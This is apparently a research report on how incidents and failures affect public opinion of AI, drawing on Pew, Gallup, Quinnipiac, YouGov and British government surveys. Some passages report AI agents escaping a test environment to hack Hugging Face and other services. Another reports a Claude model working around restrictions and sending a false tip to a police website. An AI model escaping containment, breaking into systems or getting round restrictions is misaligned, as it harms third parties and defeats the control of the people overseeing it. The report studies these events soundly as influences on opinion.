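The share of respondents with a negative view of AI rose in all three poll series between 2025 and 2026, by two points in Pew's, eight in Gallup's and eleven in Quinnipiac's. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% chose in June, so people can become somewhat more worried without changing category. Quinnipiac offers no middle answer. Its share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while its positive share fell by only four points, so many of the new critics may have had no opinion before. Gallup's rise only returned the negative share to about its 2023 level.

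Worry about jobs grew at the same time. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's polls between April 2025 and March 2026, and from 73% to 79% in Gallup's. In August 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) noted that worry over job loss had appeared throughout its research on AI. Anyone who attributes a rise in concern to a chatbot scandal also has to rule out worry about jobs as the cause.

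### Deaths of young users and the Grok scandals

In 2024 a mother sued the company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to their son's suicide. More families sued OpenAI or Character.AI before the end of 2025.

No pollster asked the same question about OpenAI, Character.AI or chatbots for children shortly before and after any of these lawsuits, so the lawsuits' effect on public opinion is unknown. The Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac polls from before and after the lawsuits are about a year apart, and both Grok scandals happened in between.

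In Gallup's data, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose most among people aged 18 to 29, from 36% to 47%. That rise may reflect worry about jobs rather than chatbot incidents, since the share of that age group who expected AI to reduce jobs rose even more, from 62% to 75%. In Annenberg's summer survey, 61% of adults expected AI to have a negative impact on children's safety online over the next ten years. Of the six areas in that survey, only privacy had a worse balance of answers. Annenberg had not asked about children's safety in its spring survey, so this figure can't show whether the lawsuits changed anyone's mind.

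Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI apologised. Around the start of 2026, users used it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

In the first half of 2025, before the July scandal, 30% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society, according to YouGov. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,122 people from 8 to 11 August, 32% did. The August survey had a margin of error of 3.9 points, so general optimism about AI was effectively the same a month after the scandal as it had been earlier in the year. It could still have fallen in July and recovered, as acceptance of self-driving cars did within about a month of the Tempe crash. YouGov did not ask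 about Grok or xAI in these surveys, and their reputations may have suffered more.

The evidence on the January scandal is weaker. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, not significantly different from the previous September. The scandal happened between the two polls, but there is little reason to expect fake sexual images to change people's expectations about jobs.

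Two other YouGov polls cannot be compared to measure the effect of the January scandal on optimism about AI, because they offered different answer options. In August 2025, 32% expected AI to have positive effects on society, compared with 16% in a March 2026 poll reported by YouGov (2026). The August survey offered "very positive" and "somewhat positive", whereas the March poll offered "entirely positive" and "mostly positive", along with an option for equally positive and negative effects, which 27% chose. Someone who thought AI was slightly good on balance would have counted as positive in August but probably not in March.

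### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part. The incident is a strong candidate for a signal event because it appeared to show that a leading company could not contain its own systems.

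The event has no single date because the public learned about it in stages. Hugging Face announced a security breach in mid-July, and for several days the public had no reason to blame OpenAI's models. On 22 July, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026) reported the company's admission that they were responsible. A week later, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* (Moon, 2026) reported that the agents had also broken into other services. A poll respondent interviewed on 18 July might have known about the breach and thought it was an ordinary hack.

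In Quinnipiac's polls, which give the best comparison, 55% of Americans in March and 53% in September thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin of error on the change is about 4.7 points, so a true rise of more than about three points is unlikely. The break-in does not seem to have lastingly worsened Americans' view of AI's effect on their own lives.

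YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, suggests the opposite. The two results may be compatible, because YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI were. An attack by AI agents could convince people that AI is dangerous without changing their view of the assistant they use to write emails. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 34% still expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives.

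However, the break-in was not the only alarming news. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about AI risk. Those warnings could have raised concern even among people who had never heard of Hugging Face.

YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought so in a poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. The September poll was by AP-NORC, which uses a random panel, and the two questions offered somewhat different choices. The results are therefore not comparable, and concern about the pace of AI probably did not fall by seven points after the break-in.

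No poll measured trust in OpenAI just before and just after its admission, but surveys from the autumn show that AI companies were unpopular. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five people in Britain said they were not fans of the AI giants. On 25 September, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026) asked Britons whether AI companies could control their models and stop people from using them to hack confidential data. That question fits the incident well, but YouGov asked it two months too late to provide a baseline.

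In the September Quinnipiac poll, more Americans said they were concerned about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous agents doing so (33%). This is one reason an attack by autonomous agents might damage public opinion of AI less than its drama suggests. Some people may see a runaway agent as a failure by those who tested it, which would lower their trust in OpenAI more than their willingness to use AI.

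### Anthropic's report of unintended actions

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in one case a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

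The Ipsos poll that Roser cites began on the same day as Anthropic's report, so it surveyed no one before the report. AP-NORC's September poll came before it but asked a different question. Americans answered YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) on 5 November, but by then they had also been through a midterm election campaign in which AI was an issue. No poll isolates the effect of Anthropic's report, so it is unknown whether the report changed opinion.

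This case would be useful to study because Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself. If openness limits the loss of trust, as the shared-part model suggests, Anthropic's report should have reduced trust less than an outside investigation revealing the same facts would have.

### Why concern and use can rise together

More Americans began using AI while their opinion of it got worse, or at least did not improve. According to YouGov, 59% used AI tools at least occasionally at the end of 2024, up from 51% that March. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, and the share who volunteered that they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that Americans were using chatbots more than ever. Half of Britons likewise use AI every week despite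 their worries, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

At first sight this is odd, because people who use AI like it more. In the YouGov survey from the first half of 2025, 17% of weekly users expected a negative effect on society, compared with 50% of everyone else. The overall figure was 40%, which implies that about 30% of adults were weekly users:

0.3 × 17% + 0.7 × 50% ≈ 40%

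Suppose weekly use then rose to 40% of adults, and every new user came to share the views of existing users. The negative share would fall to

0.4 × 17% + 0.6 × 50% ≈ 37%

But the negative share rose between 2025 and 2026 in all three series that cover both years (Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac). Either the new users kept their doubts, or opinion became worse among users, non-users or both. So the difference between users and non-users probably comes largely from who chooses to use AI, as with people who have and haven't ridden in a self-driving car.

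People can also answer questions about society and about themselves differently. In the same YouGov survey, 40% expected a negative effect on society but only 28% expected one on their own lives. A student may find a chatbot useful for revision and still worry that it will take the jobs she is studying for. Others may use AI because their employer expects them to, without really accepting it.

People can use AI often without trusting it much if they check its answers. In the March Quinnipiac poll, half of Americans said they used AI for research, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. That share had hardly changed in a year.

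People who know more about AI seem more likely to be very concerned or very excited about it. Among people who said they knew a great deal, 50% were very concerned and 12% were very excited, compared with 31% and 3% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Dreksler and colleagues also found that people who understand more about AI can be more worried about particular risks. If using AI teaches people about it, greater use could increase concern.

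AI use can also fall. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in February–March and June–July 2026. The share who had used or interacted with AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. The margin of error on each change is about four points, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance alone. School holidays may explain part of the fall, but daily use also fell among people aged 65 and over, from 17% to 11%. Opinion of AI's effect on the country did not get worse over those months, so falling use, like rising use, is a poor guide to opinion.

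App downloads or visitor numbers after an incident would be a poor substitute for a poll. People who kept using ChatGPT after the Hugging Face news may have had no convenient alternative, or may have seen no connection between a hacking test and their own use.

### How frequent incidents hide their own effects

Pew's annual poll results have barely changed since 2023. This could be because incidents don't affect opinion, or because their effects fade before the next poll.

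Suppose there is one widely reported incident each month, each raises concern by three points, and half of any rise disappears within a month. Once this has gone on for a while, the remains of earlier incidents add up to

3 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 3 points

just before each new incident, and the new one brings the total to 6. Concern moves between three and six points above the level it would have without incidents, and averages a little over four. A poll in the same week of each year would find the same number every time, because the series contains no incident-free period to compare with.

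A before-and-after survey could detect the monthly jump, but only with large samples. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 53% would require about 4,400 people in each poll, before allowing for weighting. Pew interviewed 3,488 people in June 2026. The polls would also have to be only days apart, because almost a third of the three-point effect would be gone after two weeks.

Incidents could still affect the trend if they became more frequent. With two a month in the example instead of one, average concern would be more than four points higher. Chatbots and agents now do far more than they did in 2023, so widely reported incidents have probably become more common, yet Pew's figure has not risen beyond its 2023 level. Either each incident has a small effect or something else, perhaps people's own good experiences, has offset their effect. Quinnipiac's rise between April 2025 and March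 2026 fits accumulating incidents better, but it also fits growing worry about jobs.

Polls can detect quick changes in opinion on AI when people have a more definite reason to change their minds. In the four months between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6%. Among the 1,241 people interviewed both times, the rise was 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). People who oppose data centres often mention local, concrete concerns such as electricity costs (72% of opponents in Quinnipiac's March poll) and water use (64%). The people interviewed in both Annenberg surveys did not significantly change their view of AI's effect on the country, so a sharp change in attitude to one part of the AI industry need not spread to AI as a whole.

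A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares the dates of chatbot or agent incidents, or the volume of news about them, with attitudes to AI or with app use. This is partly because the data are poor. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies as a gap in research on public opinion of AI.

The Annenberg survey could have helped to fill this gap, because its summer interviews ended on 19 July, a few days before OpenAI's admission. Interviewing the same people again in August would have given a before-and-after comparison with almost no change in who answered. Researchers would still have had to allow for variation in individual answers, since the correlation between the same person's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, although the average barely changed. Separate questions about OpenAI, chatbots and AI reading medical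 scans would have shown how far any loss of acceptance spread. Willingness to rely on AI alone to read scans had little room to fall. In Quinnipiac's March poll, only 3% of Americans would have done so even if the AI tool had proved more accurate than a human, and 81% wanted both AI and a human.

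## Failures outside AI: reactors, software scandals and outages

Polls around self-driving car crashes and chatbot incidents can show only how AI failures affect opinion of AI. To learn whether failures in other technologies also affect it, pollsters would have to ask about AI before and after a failure that didn't involve AI. They have rarely set out to do this, though a few surveys came close by accident.

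| Event | What researchers or pollsters measured | Opinion of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Costs and opposition within nuclear power | No |
| Fukushima accident, 2011 | Amount of US news about risk | No |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Amount of US news about other risks | No |
| Controversy over genetically modified food | Later opinion of nanotechnology | No |
| Horizon scandal, January 2024 | Trust in the Post Office | Yes, in separate surveys four months before and seven months after |
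| British data breaches, 2023 and 2024 | Confidence in how organisations handle data | Yes, in the same surveys |
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | Worry about relying on IT | Yes, in separate surveys a year before and just after |
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Opinion of self-driving cars, months before and months after | Only of self-driving cars |

### Reactor accidents

Kasperson and colleagues only conjectured about how the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania affected opinion of chemicals and genetic engineering, but they were more confident about its spillover within the nuclear industry. They wrote that the escaped radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but that the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation, reduced the operation of reactors worldwide and increased opposition to nuclear power.

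Even a poll showing more worry about chemicals after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident would be hard to interpret, because chemical disasters in the same period also gave the public reasons to worry. In August 1978, less than a year before the reactor accident, President Carter declared an emergency at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on chemical waste. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

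The Fukushima accident in Japan is better suited to a before-and-after survey, because it was unexpected and began on a known day, 11 March 2011. Within Japan, though, the earthquake and tsunami that caused it also killed thousands of people, so a gloomier public mood afterwards might have had little to do with the reactors. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. If acceptance of technology depends on institutional trust, that finding should have reduced acceptance of other technologies more than the meltdown itself did. But Pew and the British government began asking regularly about AI only in 2021, so their surveys cannot show whether the accident changed opinion of AI.

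News coverage offers an indirect test. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) analysed 271,854 articles about risk that 17 US news outlets published between January 2000 and July 2021. They used software to sort the articles into seven categories, including health, environment and technology, then looked for days with unusually heavy coverage after allowing for seasonal patterns and long-term growth. A story counted as a signal event if it produced at least two such days within 30 days, with 15 or more articles on each.

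Fukushima was one of the fourteen events that qualified. It fell in the environment category, which passed 1,000 articles a year only in 2011. If the accident had made American journalists warier of technology in general, the technology category might also have had a surge, but that category's only signal event was the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Bryce and colleagues found only two cases of surges spreading from one category to another, the "War on Terror" and COVID-19. Both had direct practical links to the other categories. The 11 September attackers used airliners, and articles about air safety rose by 290% afterwards. The pandemic closed schools and stadiums.

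The Fukushima accident was big news in the US, but it didn't lead the press to raise wider alarm about technology. This is weak evidence about public opinion, because readers can draw conclusions that journalists don't print.

### How a large event can hide others

A large event can also push other risks out of the news. During the pandemic, US risk news grew by 72% overall, led by articles about infectious disease. Articles about job security rose by 255% and those about children's education by 216%, because the pandemic affected both. But coverage of the opioid crisis and of women's health fell. Bryce and colleagues believe they are the first to document this effect. They found it for the pandemic but not for all 14 events, so it may take an event as large as COVID-19 to produce it.

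A reactor accident or a banking collapse could hide its own spillover if it kept AI stories out of the news in the same way. In the earlier example, one AI incident a month raises concern by three points and half of any rise disappears within a month, so concern normally stands at six points just after an incident. If a reactor accident kept that month's incident out of the news, concern would be only three points. If the accident also made people two points warier of AI, concern would be five points. That is one point lower than usual, so a pollster might conclude that the accident had made people slightly more comfortable with AI.

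The signal events in the study received 40 days of coverage on average, with a range of two to 169 days. Researchers who survey people in the weeks after a major event should therefore ask whether they have recently heard anything about AI. Otherwise, they can't tell spillover from a lack of AI news.

### The controversy that nanotechnology did not inherit

In the early 2000s, many people expected nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, to face the same public opposition as genetically modified food. A 2004 report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering described possible parallels with biotechnology and nuclear power. Scientists and companies feared stigma, while environmental and consumer groups demanded strong regulation before large-scale use.

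In *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication*, Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield (2011) describe a review of 22 studies from North America, Europe and Japan between 2002 and 2009. Nine of the surveys asked people to weigh benefits against risks, and in seven of them a majority thought the benefits were greater. On average 44% were unsure, so "a majority" probably means a majority of those who had an opinion. In surveys that asked about familiarity, just over half the participants knew nothing about nanotechnology.

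In the shared-part model, people who know little about a technology have more to learn from news about a similar one, so ignorance should have made spillover easier. But people transfer a bad reputation only if they see a connection, and many seem to have connected nanotechnology with new technology in general. In group discussions in the US and Britain, participants thought of new technology as good for society and judged nanotechnology accordingly, so a good reputation spread instead of a bad one.

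Pidgeon and colleagues also note that there had been no large nanotechnology accident, and that an analysis of American and British media from 2000 to 2009 found very little coverage of the technology's health and environmental risks. Environmental groups also stayed involved in the debate, unlike in the biotechnology controversy. The lack of a backlash therefore shows that a related technology's bad reputation wasn't enough by itself to cause one. It doesn't show how people would have reacted to a nanotechnology accident, or whether the food controversy would have made their reaction worse.

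The surveys also cannot rule out a small spillover. Support for nanotechnology might have been even higher without the controversy over genetically modified crops. The best hint is that people were particularly sensitive about nanotechnology in food, although they may simply be more careful about anything they eat. To find out, researchers would need to compare views on nanotechnology between people who objected to genetically modified food and similar people who did not.

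Pidgeon and colleagues' result counts against the idea that public hostility passes automatically from one new technology to the next. The comparison with nanotechnology is less reassuring for AI, however, because nearly everyone in Britain has heard of AI and it has had many incidents of its own. None of the surveys they describe measured opinion of AI.

### Horizon and trust in the Post Office

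Between 1999 and 2015 the British Post Office prosecuted more than 700 of the people who ran its branches, because its accounting system, Horizon, wrongly showed money missing. Horizon, which came from the Japanese company Fujitsu, was ordinary software with ordinary faults and contained no AI.

The polling company Savanta interviews more than a million consumers a year about over 2,500 British brands. According to *Trust in Post Office plummets following outrage over Horizon scandal* (Gregory, 2024), the share who trusted the Post Office fell from 83% in April 2023 to 69% a year later. Among people over 50, the share who would consider using its services fell from 60% to 40% in less than a year.

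Trust in the Post Office fell by ten points in January 2024 alone, the month in which the broadcaster ITV showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about the victims' campaign. The main facts had been public for years. A judge had ruled in 2019 that Horizon's errors could have caused the shortfalls, and the Court of Appeal had later quashed dozens of convictions. The public turned against the Post Office when the drama made the story vivid, long after the software had failed, so researchers measuring the effect of such a scandal need to choose their baseline date carefully.

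An article by the Economics Observatory, a British website on economic research, argues that when digital systems fail and nobody is held accountable, the public loses confidence in the technology as well as in the organisations that use it. It adds that more is at stake with AI, and compares Horizon with the machine learning that a government department uses to assess benefit claims. The article has no survey data, and Savanta's figures, which concern trust in one organisation, support only the claim about organisations.

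### British opinion of AI before and after the drama

The British government's tracking survey, for which Savanta also ran the interviews, allows a rough check of the claim about technology. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), covers 4,225 people who answered online in August 2023, four months before the drama. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers 4,947 people who answered online in the summer of 2024.

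At first glance the British became far keener on AI in that year. In 2023, 14% expected it to have a positive impact on society, and in 2024, 43% did. But the two surveys grouped the answers differently. People chose a number from 0 to 10, and only 8 or more counted as positive in 2023, while 6 was enough in 2024. Several other questions stayed the same:

| Answer | August 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
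| AI will have a positive impact on healthcare | 51% | 52% |
| AI will have a positive impact on education | 39% | 41% |
| AI will have a negative impact on job opportunities for people like them | 43% | 40% |
| Use a chatbot in their personal life at least monthly | 34% | 40% |
| Trust the government to act in their best interest | 31% | 38% |
| Trust the National Health Service (NHS) to use data effectively | 78% | 73% |
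| Organisations that misuse data are held accountable | 45% | 40% |

Opinion of AI did not worsen on any of the three questions about its impact. The margin of error on these changes is about two points, somewhat more after weighting, so hopes for AI in healthcare are unlikely to have fallen by more than about two points.

Some spillover is still possible. Suppose the scandal affected opinion of AI only among the 14% of adults who stopped trusting the Post Office. If one in seven of them also stopped being hopeful about AI in healthcare, the national figure would fall by two points, which the survey might miss. If half of them did, it would fall by seven points, which the survey would almost certainly detect unless something else pushed the figure up.

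Other changes may well have offset any effect of the scandal. Britain elected a new government on 4 July 2024, a few weeks before most of the interviews, and trust in government rose by seven points. If acceptance of AI depends on trust in institutions, the scandal should have lowered it and the election should have raised it, so one might expect a flat result. More people had also tried chatbots, which may have reassured some of them.

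The 2023 survey was also a poor baseline, because its interviews took place amid news of data breaches at the Electoral Commission and Northern Ireland's police service. In August 2023, 65% of those who remembered a news story about data said it had been mainly negative, compared with 56% in 2024. If the breaches had already put people off AI in 2023, the later survey would show a smaller fall.

People's feelings about AI became slightly stronger in both directions between 2023 and 2024. When asked for one word to describe how they felt about AI, 12% of those who gave a valid answer wrote "scary" in 2023 and 14% in 2024. The share who wrote "good" rose from 1.5% to 3.6%. The survey did not ask whether people would accept AI in their own care, and someone who expects it to improve healthcare can still refuse to let it read their scan.

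Of the survey's figures, Horizon seems most likely to have changed the one on accountability. The share of people who thought organisations faced consequences for misusing data fell by five points, well outside the margin of error. In the Post Office scandal, nobody faced consequences for years, but respondents were not asked which organisations they had in mind.

### Two data breaches

The breaches that spoiled the baseline provide another test. On 8 August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland accidentally published personal details of its officers and staff. The breach returned to the news in May 2024, when the data regulator announced a £750,000 fine. The 2024 survey included 530 people in Northern Ireland, whose answers can be compared with those from the rest of the UK.

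The breach seems to have affected public attitudes in Northern Ireland. There, 51% of people remembered seeing a recent news story about data, compared with 44% in England and Wales and 42% in Scotland. They were also less likely than Londoners to feel in control of their data. Northern Ireland was the only part of the UK where this difference was statistically significant, and DSIT suggests that coverage of the breach may be the reason.

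People in Northern Ireland were less hopeful about AI than Londoners, but so were people in Scotland and Wales. DSIT compared the regions after allowing for age, gender, education, social class, ethnicity and whether people could explain AI. If half of otherwise similar Londoners expected AI to have a positive impact on society, its estimates imply that about 36% would in Northern Ireland, 34% in Scotland and 38% in Wales. If the police data breach in Northern Ireland had made people there warier of AI, the region should have stood out from Scotland and Wales, but its figure fell between theirs.

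This is some of the most direct evidence on failures that did not involve AI, because it includes a failure, a sign that people noticed it and a question about AI. But the figure for Northern Ireland has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so a five-point effect could easily go undetected. People there may also have been more hopeful than the Scots and Welsh before the breach.

In June 2024, criminals leaked NHS patients' data. The share of the public who trusted the NHS to use data effectively was five percentage points lower that summer than a year earlier, and the share who trusted it to be open about its use of data fell from 72% to 69%. General trust in the NHS stayed at 85%, and hopes for AI in healthcare did not fall. Confidence in the NHS's use of data fell most clearly among people over 35, yet 56% of those aged 55 and over expected AI to have a positive impact on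 healthcare, a higher share than among the public as a whole.

People seem to have lost some confidence in how a particular institution handles data without becoming more pessimistic about the AI it might use. The two surveys were a year apart, so the leak may not explain the whole fall in confidence. But if distrust of an institution's computer systems spread easily to AI, it should have appeared in healthcare.

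### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to security software from the American company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. DSIT's 2024 survey took place at about that time, so researchers could in principle have compared answers from before and after the outage.

DSIT's report gives two start dates for its online interviews, 15 July in one table and 25 July in the description of its methods, so it is unclear whether any took place before the outage. The later date fits the report's statement that the outage happened "shortly before data collection started". If that date is right, all the online responses came after the outage, and only the separate telephone survey, which began on 15 July, spanned it.

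The telephone survey covered 200 people who rarely or never use digital services. If the calls were spread evenly, about 30 took place before the outage, and only about a dozen of those people would have answered the question about AI's impact on society, far too few to detect a change. If the online interviews did begin on 15 July, about 600 people would have answered before the outage, enough to detect a change of four or five points. Anyone with the dates of the individual answers could check.

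The comparison with 2023 still shows no fall in hopes for AI soon after the outage, but it cannot separate the effect of CrowdStrike from those of Horizon, the election or anything else that happened in those eleven months. People may also have soon forgotten the outage. Of those who recalled a news story about data, only a minority mentioned the outage, and over half couldn't remember what their story had been about.

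BetaNews' *UK public worried about over reliance on IT following CrowdStrike problems* reports that over 78% of 2,000 British adults were worried about how heavily global organisations rely on IT systems and software providers. The poll was commissioned by the organiser of the International Cyber Expo, a security trade show, which had an interest in a high figure. There is no earlier poll to compare it with, so just as many people might have been worried before the CrowdStrike outage. The published results do not cover AI.

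The pollsters could have tested the outage's effect on acceptance of AI better by asking one more question, about respondents' willingness to use AI. In the sample, 18% said the outage had affected them personally, while 55% were unaffected but knew about it. Which group someone fell into depended largely on whether their airline, bank or doctor used CrowdStrike, which has little to do with their opinion of AI. Comparing the two groups' answers would not have required a poll from before the outage, though with a margin of error of about six points it would have missed a small effect.

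In *Trustworthy Technology* (2025), a report by BCS, the British professional body for IT, 60% of 2,202 adults said they had been through a major system outage, and 45% said they had received wrong or late service because of an IT problem. Yet 67% of working adults were confident that their employer's systems were managed responsibly and securely. Most people seem to treat outages as a routine inconvenience, which fits the idea that familiar failures have little signal value.

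The same poll suggests that people may group AI with other computing. In it, 85% agreed that IT professionals working on systems that affect the public should have to join a public register, and 82% thought that people in high-impact AI jobs should have to be chartered or registered. BCS runs such a register and would benefit from these rules. Still, people seem to want much the same accountability from both groups, which would make it easier for them to extend blame from one group to the other.

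Britain now has a survey that could detect fairly small effects on attitudes to AI. DSIT (2026) surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months and 74% worried that its information might be inaccurate. DSIT invited people at random addresses in three batches, starting in November, January and February. If a large outage happened between two batches in a future year, researchers could compare them with a margin of error of about two percentage points. They would have to group answers by date rather than by batch, though, because people in the earlier batch could respond until the end of March.

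### When a failure stops being unrelated

The line between AI and other software isn't always clear, even to experts. In August 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, British authorities used an algorithm to help set students' grades, and ministers abandoned it after protests. The algorithm was a statistical formula that few researchers would call AI today, but it was used to make decisions about individuals in a way that many people associate with AI.

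*Most UK adults do not trust algorithms*, from Research Live, reports a YouGov poll of 2,076 adults taken within weeks of the exam scandal. It found that 53% had no faith in any organisation to use algorithms to make judgements about them. Only 7% trusted the education sector to use them, a figure also reported by BCS, which commissioned the poll. Social services and the armed forces scored equally low, although neither was involved in the grading. The scandal may have spread distrust evenly across the public sector, but more probably people had distrusted such algorithms all along. Without an earlier poll for comparison, the figures can't show which explanation is right. The poll also asked about algorithms rather than AI.

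In December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis had not had a comparable breakdown in the city before, but many of them stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars could cross junctions without working lights but sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe, and that the number of requests had caused delays.

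The same power cut could be a failure of AI for one person and an unrelated failure for another. A useful test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI. No AI caused the fire, and food in people's freezers would have spoiled anyway. But a driver stuck behind a robotaxi experienced a failure of AI, because a human in the robotaxi's place would probably have crossed the junction.

Under this test, Horizon and the CrowdStrike outage are failures unrelated to AI. So is the American ground stop of November 2026, if officials were right that the AI-supported system SMART played no part. The test classifies the harms people suffered, but a survey would still have to ask what they believed caused them.

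The San Francisco polls by GrowSF and the Chronicle can't separate the two kinds of harm, because they took place months before and months after the power cut and offered different answer options. To isolate the effect of the power cut, pollsters would have needed to compare opinions of AI between people who lost power but never met a stranded robotaxi and neighbours whose lights stayed on. The two groups should have been fairly similar, since the electricity network determined who lost power.

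Some wariness of AI after another technology fails is reasonable even if AI didn't cause the failure. AI that reads a hospital's scans may need the same electricity, internet connection and security software as everything else there. The CrowdStrike outage is therefore a good reason to ask whether a hospital can still read scans when its computers are down, but almost no reason to think the AI will misread a scan when they are working. In a survey whose only question is whether people "trust AI in healthcare", both worries would count as the same loss of trust.

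## Trust in institutions and opinion of AI

Although hopes for AI in Britain barely changed after the Horizon scandal and the data breaches, surveys find that people who trust institutions tend to like AI more. Surveys can measure the strength of this link, but it is much harder to show that either causes the other.

### Predicting opinion of AI from other opinions

The World Values Survey now asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 national samples, from Bangladesh to Sweden. About 4,700 had not heard of AI, and some others gave no opinion. Of the 33,803 who gave an opinion, 57% thought AI was good for humanity.

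Flanders and Nungsari trained a machine-learning model to predict whether people liked AI from their background and their answers to questions that weren't about AI. Given one person who liked AI and one who did not, the model gave the higher score to the person who liked AI 76.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That figure is not the share of variation explained, but it can be roughly converted. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between them in standard deviations is d = 1.04. With p as the share who like AI, 0.574:

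share explained = d² / (d² + 1/(p(1 − p))) = 1.08 / (1.08 + 4.09) ≈ 21%

So about 79% of the variation is left unexplained, even with well over two hundred pieces of information about each person.

The strongest predictor was whether people thought science and technology made the world better or worse. It ranked among the ten best predictors in at least half of the test runs in 20 of the 24 countries, while the next most consistent predictor did so in only five. Without it, the model's success rate fell from 76.9% to 74.7%, and the share of variation it explained fell from about 21% to 18%. The drop is small because other answers contain much of the same information.

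To see how the link varied, Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into 11 groups with similar values and backgrounds, without using their opinion of AI. In nine groups, people who were one standard deviation more optimistic about science, a typical gap between two people in the same country, were 4.7 to 16.6 percentage points more likely to favour AI. In the other two groups, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero.

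Group membership predicted almost nothing about whether a person favoured AI. The share who did ranged from 49.1% among religious social traditionalists to 62.2% among secular people who put personal choice first, but differences between the groups accounted for 0.7% of the variation between individuals.

Trust was a weaker and less consistent predictor than optimism about science. People who thought others trustworthy were more likely to favour AI. But after accounting for their other answers, having more confidence in government than their compatriots sometimes predicted an unfavourable view. The patterns also did not generalise well across countries. A model trained on 23 countries and tested on the 24th had an average success rate of 65.4%, and it did little better than chance in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco.

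The unexplained 79% does not measure the effect of AI's record, because some of it is noise. The correlation of 0.64 between the same people's answers in the two Annenberg surveys suggests that about a third of the variation in such answers is random or reflects a recent change of mind. The rest could come from people's jobs, their friends or what they have read about AI. AI's record may also affect the explained part, because someone who finds a chatbot useful may become more optimistic about technology in general.

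### How much trust adds

Surveys designed around trust find a clearer link. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, surveyed 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in the UK in November 2024. Respondents rated their trust in AI, the government, university scientists and other people from 1 to 7. Pickering and colleagues estimated how much more people trusted AI for each extra point of trust in each of the others, allowing for age, gender, education, politics, household finances and willingness to take risks.

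| One extra point of trust in | Extra trust in AI, Japan | Extra trust in AI, UK |
|---|---|---|
| University scientists | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| The government | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Other people | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The three kinds of trust and the background variables together explained 21% of the variation in trust in AI in Japan and 16% in the UK. A person with complete trust in the government would trust AI about one point more than a similar person with none. This difference is meaningful, but many people could still distrust the government and like AI.

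When Pickering and colleagues added people's confidence in using AI, fear of it and optimism about it, the share of variation they could explain rose to 27% in Japan and 38% in the UK. At least in the UK, feelings about AI itself seem to matter more than trust in institutions. Part of the rise is unsurprising, because asking people whether AI scares them is close to asking whether they trust it.

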